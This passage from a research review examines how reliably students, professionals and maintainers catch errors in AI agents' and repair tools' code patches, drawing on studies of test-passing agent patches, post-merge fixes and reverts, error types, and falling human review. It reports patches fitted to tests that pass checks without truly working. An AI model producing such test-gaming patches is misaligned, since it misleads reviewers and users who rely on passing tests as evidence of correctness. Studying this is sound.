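After the researchers adjusted for other differences, years of experience, experience with Java and frequency of reviewing didn't predict who found either vulnerability. The experiment could have missed a moderate effect, though. For each step up the scale of professional experience, the 95% confidence interval runs from 32% lower odds of finding the logged password to 42% higher odds. Reviewers who were more in the habit of thinking about vulnerabilities when writing code were more likely to find the logged password, with odds about 2.3 times as high for each step up that scale.

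After the review, the researchers revealed both vulnerabilities and asked participants why they had missed them. Participants who had been told nothing about security most often said they missed the logged password because they were concentrating on something else (nine mentions, against four for a lack of knowledge). They more often attributed missing MD5 to a lack of knowledge or experience (ten mentions) than to a different focus (five). The one person in this group who found the logged password worked at a bank that warns staff about exactly this mistake. Another participant, who missed MD5, wrote that they "would assume there would be some separate security assessment".

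These answers fit the numbers, though people aren't always right about why they missed something. The request directed people's attention to security, but it helped less when they didn't know enough to recognise a problem. Seven people who looked for security problems and still missed MD5 said they lacked the knowledge.

Reviewers of a repair start with a bug report, which directs their attention to the reported failure. Asking them to find an input that worked before the patch and fails after it might therefore help them notice deleted functionality and wrong conditions, but nobody seems to have tested this. A test would also need to count false alarms. Braz and colleagues report only how many people found the vulnerabilities, and the request in their study may also have led people to object to harmless code.

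Experience could also affect how much people trust a machine's repair. Papotti and colleagues cite two studies of trust, by Alarcon and others (2020) and Ryan and others (2019), but neither gives miss rates because trusting a repair is different from finding its errors. Ryan and others compared experienced and inexperienced developers and found no significant difference in their willingness to rely on the repair program after reviewing the repairs.

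No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have had people with different amounts of experience review AI-written code with known faults. Recent evidence on experienced people comes mostly from maintainers and the histories of real projects.

### What maintainers reject

The most direct evidence on maintainers is METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, recruited four maintainers: two from scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 agent patches for problems in their own projects. Of these, 265 had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests, and METR used the other 31 for a separate check. The patches came from five models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

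The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, without knowing which patches were human. METR asked them to ignore missing tests but otherwise review as they normally would. They couldn't run their usual automated checks, but they knew the patches had passed the benchmark's tests.

Maintainers in METR's study accepted only 68% of the human patches, although their projects had merged all of them years earlier. They accepted between a third and a half of the agent patches that had passed the tests. METR treats 68% as the best score a patch could reasonably get and divides the agents' acceptance rates by it. By this measure, the maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the agents' test-passing patches.

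The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection: the patch didn't solve the problem or had bugs, it broke other code, or the code was poor in some other way, such as being too long or ignoring the project's conventions. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches didn't work properly. With Claude Opus 4, many problems moved from failing the tests to being rejected only for code quality, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than the Claude models'.

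Maintainers do catch functional errors that the tests miss, but a rejection doesn't necessarily mean they caught one. They rated about 85% of the human-written patches as at least 80% of the way to something they would merge, so many of the rejections probably concerned details or matters of taste.

METR didn't check whether the patches that maintainers accepted had errors, so the study gives no miss rate. Somebody could estimate one by running stronger tests, such as those from SWE-ABS, on the same patches. All three projects are in SWE-bench Verified, so the tests for their problems already exist.

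Rejections in everyday project work are an even poorer guide to what maintainers catch. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examines 353 rejected pull requests from agents. Only 126 (36%) showed visible evidence that the agent had failed. Another 110 were closed for reasons such as duplication or inactivity, and 117 had no stated reason.

### Changes that projects merged and then repaired

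Researchers can learn what maintainers miss by looking at what happens after a merge. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, followed agents' pull requests in popular open-source projects. For each one, they looked for a later pull request that was labeled as a fix, changed at least one of the same files, and was merged within 30 days. An AI model then judged whether the later change really repaired the earlier one. A person checked a sample of the repairs the model identified and found that 90% were genuine.

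Of 4,505 merged agent pull requests, 22.9% were followed by a possible fix within 30 days and 4.5% by a verified one. In a shorter period for which the researchers had data on both agents and humans, 3.7% of the agents' changes and 2.3% of the humans' needed a verified fix. Within the same repositories, the odds of needing one were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes as for humans' (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39).

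The changes that later needed a fix had received only slightly less review than the others. Within a repository, the clearest warning sign was the number of commits (saved sets of changes) in the pull request. Pull requests with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds of needing a later fix.

Other studies have produced results more favourable to agents. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, counted reverts, commits that undo an earlier commit. Developers reverted work by the AI tools Claude Code and Aider less often than human work in the same projects, but reverted work by OpenHands, another AI tool, more often. *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* (2026) reports that agents' pull requests contained fewer potential breaking changes, which could stop other code from working. Developers sometimes make such changes on purpose, so this isn't a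 count of errors.

| Study | What the researchers counted | Agents | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | Merged pull requests with a verified fix within 30 days | 3.7% | 2.3% |
| Khosravani and Mockus | Reverted commits, Claude Code | 1.1% | 1.6% |
| | Reverted commits, Aider | 0.17% | 0.90% |
| | Reverted commits, OpenHands | 1.38% | 1.03% |
| *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* | Pull requests with a potential breaking change | 11.3% | 21.2% |

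*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) also compared agents with humans within projects, using 2,275 merged pull requests from each group. The agents' changes introduced bugs about as often as the humans' or less often, and most of the differences were not statistically significant.

Some of the disagreement probably comes from how people use the tools. Khosravani and Mockus found that OpenAI's Codex opens many pull requests but leaves almost no identifiable commits, while Claude Code does the reverse. A developer who runs an agent in their own editor can correct its work before committing, and those corrections never appear in the project's history. The tasks differ too. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that people mostly use agents for repetitive, well-structured work, which should be easier to get right.

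One of Khosravani and Mockus's measures may have favoured agents. For each bug fix made by a human, they checked who had last changed the same file. Claude Code had made the last change only a third as often as its share of commits would predict. But this measure leaves out bugs that an agent fixed. In the study by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, the same agent opened 70% of the verified fixes to its own earlier work, so a count of human fixes could omit most repairs of agents' errors.

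This evidence doesn't show whether agents' merged changes are more or less likely than human ones to need repair. The study that verified individual fixes found agents somewhat worse, but its data end in July 2025 and the agents have changed since.

### Which errors surface later

None of these comparisons sorts the repairs by type of error. Tufano, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Code Issues*, sorted commits this way, using those in which developers blamed an AI tool for the fault being corrected. They read 914 candidate commits and confirmed 230. They also read conversations between developers and ChatGPT and found 453 exchanges in which the developer or ChatGPT pointed out or admitted a mistake in the code.

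A mistake in the first collection had already entered a project, while people usually caught those in the second before that point. Comparing the two gives a rough idea of which errors get past the person using the tool:

| Error | Repaired after commit (of 230) | Caught in conversation (of 453) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong parameters in a call | 16 (7.0%) | 12 (2.6%) |
| Wrong condition | 11 (4.8%) | 4 (0.9%) |
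| Special case not handled | 13 (5.7%) | 25 (5.5%) |
| Feature only partly built | 8 (3.5%) | 27 (6.0%) |
| Wrong overall method | 7 (3.0%) | 54 (11.9%) |
| Accidental deletion | 2 (0.9%) | 2 (0.4%) |

The share of wrong conditions was about five times as high among the later repairs as among the mistakes caught early. This agrees with the earlier evidence that a wrong condition can look entirely natural. Wrong overall methods made up a larger share of the mistakes caught early, probably because the code visibly fails when somebody tries it. Deletions are too rare in both columns to support any conclusion.

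These percentages are not miss rates. The counts are small, the conversations involve only ChatGPT while the search for commits covered 17 tools, and the code includes new features as well as repairs. Many of the developers were presumably checking code they had requested themselves, which differs from reviewing someone else's patch. The first collection includes a mistake only if the developer found it and blamed the AI in writing.

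One such message reads "Fix bugs introduced by Copilot (and my poor review skills)". The developer had noticed a problem with a function call but thought a type was wrong. Copilot had actually called `selectRelevantChunks` where the program needed `selectChunks`. Both functions exist and have similar names, so only someone who knew what each did could have spotted the mistake.

Tufano and colleagues also interviewed 20 people who use AI coding tools, 17 of them practitioners with 4 to 25 years of experience. Nineteen said that the tools produce subtle bugs that are hard to spot by reading. This is their impression rather than a measurement, but experienced people evidently don't assume they would catch these bugs.

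Automated analysis can find some errors that nobody has reported yet. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) describes what one analysis tool, SonarQube, flagged in agents' merged bug fixes. SonarQube flagged likely bugs less often than untidy code, but often gave them its highest severity rating. One recurring example was a loop over a value that can't be looped over. This kind of tool can detect code that would be wrong in any program, but not code that breaks a rule specific to one program, such as the shop's discount starting at 100.

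### Why reverts undercount misses

A missed error leads to a revert only if someone encounters the failure, traces it to the patch and decides to undo the whole change. Developers often add a correction instead, so counts of reverts omit those cases. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues include corrections, but only if they arrive within 30 days, carry the right label and change a file that the patch also changed. The researchers regard their rates as minimums.

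Some errors are especially likely to escape detection. If a patch gives the shop's discount to every order, customers with small orders pay too little and have no reason to complain. The shifted boundary affects only orders of exactly 100. The guard in `greeting` hid the failed search for Ana's account, but the eventual repair belongs in `find_customer`. If that function is in another file, the method used by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues wouldn't connect the repair with the guard. A security hole can stay open for years before anyone reports it.

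The counts therefore overrepresent errors that cause obvious failures soon after the merge. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that half of the fixes made within 30 days came in the first week.

An older figure suggests how large the gap could be. In *A Human Study of Patch Maintainability*, Fry, Landau and Weimer cite a study of twelve years of operating-system patches, in which 15% to 24% of the human fixes for bugs found after release were incorrect. If 15% of the human changes that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues followed had also been wrong, their 2.3% would represent about one error in six. The true proportion could be quite different, because operating systems are hard to fix and the pull requests included many easier changes.

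Post-merge counts can also overstate human misses, because no human reviewed many of the changes. In projects that receive pull requests from both agents and people, *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports a recorded review for 71% of the agents' pull requests. Other agents did all the reviewing for 58% of those reviewed, so about 30% of the agents' pull requests had a recorded human review. Maintainers may have read some of the rest without leaving a comment.

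Human attention also seems to be declining. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that in open-source projects for AI research, human reviewers were by June 2026 writing about a third as many comments per line on AI-assisted changes as they had written per line in early 2024. For people who run fleets of agents, the share of pull requests with a formal human review had dropped below 30%.

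The rate of faults found after merging includes both errors that reviewers overlooked and errors in code they never read. Separating the two would require records of which code each reviewer read, or an experiment in which maintainers review patches whose errors the researchers already know.

### The evidence by error type and reviewer

The next table collects the results for each kind of error. "Professionals" are developers from outside the project. The developers whose commits Tufano and colleagues collected are under "maintainers", because most were presumably working on their own projects. The percentages are not directly comparable. For example, in the studies of Java patches, the professionals and researchers could see the reference patch but the students could not.

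| Error | Students | Professionals | Maintainers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to the tests (all kinds together) | Zhang and colleagues: accepted 16 of 21 wrong patches (76%) | Le and colleagues: 3% to 5% of judgements were misses | METR: accepted a third to a half of test-passing agent patches; no miss rate | Le and colleagues: tool authors accepted 10 of 152 wrong patches (6.6%) |
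| Deleted functionality | Papotti and colleagues: called jKali's wrong security patches correct in 3% of answers | Kim and colleagues: ranked an emptied loop last but preferred a disguised removal to a better patch; no miss rate | Tufano and colleagues: 2 of 230 later repairs; no miss rate | GenProg's developers reported 55 of 105 bugs repaired; Qi and colleagues found correct patches for 2 |
| Changed condition or boundary | Cambronero and colleagues: most who used a supplied patch chose a wrong one; exact rate unknown | Le and colleagues: rejected Nopol's stopwatch patch; one case only | Tufano and colleagues: 11 of 230 later repairs; no miss rate | Ye and colleagues: tests exposed 3 of 5 Nopol patches and 1 of 18 ACS patches labelled correct |
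| Fix in the wrong place | Liang and colleagues: 6 of 10 fixed Math41 with patches and 8 of 10 without; no miss rate | No evidence | No evidence | Ye and colleagues: CapGen's authors accepted two patches with the right statement in the wrong place |
| Vulnerability left open | Papotti and colleagues: called 10% correct, but also called 56% of correct patches wrong | Braz and colleagues: 79% missed MD5 and 97% the logged password; 39% and 54% after a request to look (new code, not repairs) | *VulnRepairEval*: three incomplete human fixes in well-known projects; no miss rate | Bui and colleagues: agreed on about 75% of labels before discussion; no miss rate |
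| Security fix that breaks other behaviour | Papotti and colleagues: called 7% correct in the main experiment and 26% in the pilot | No evidence; all patches in the study by Iannone and colleagues were correct | No evidence | No separate figure; the 75% agreement found by Bui and colleagues covers both kinds of security error |
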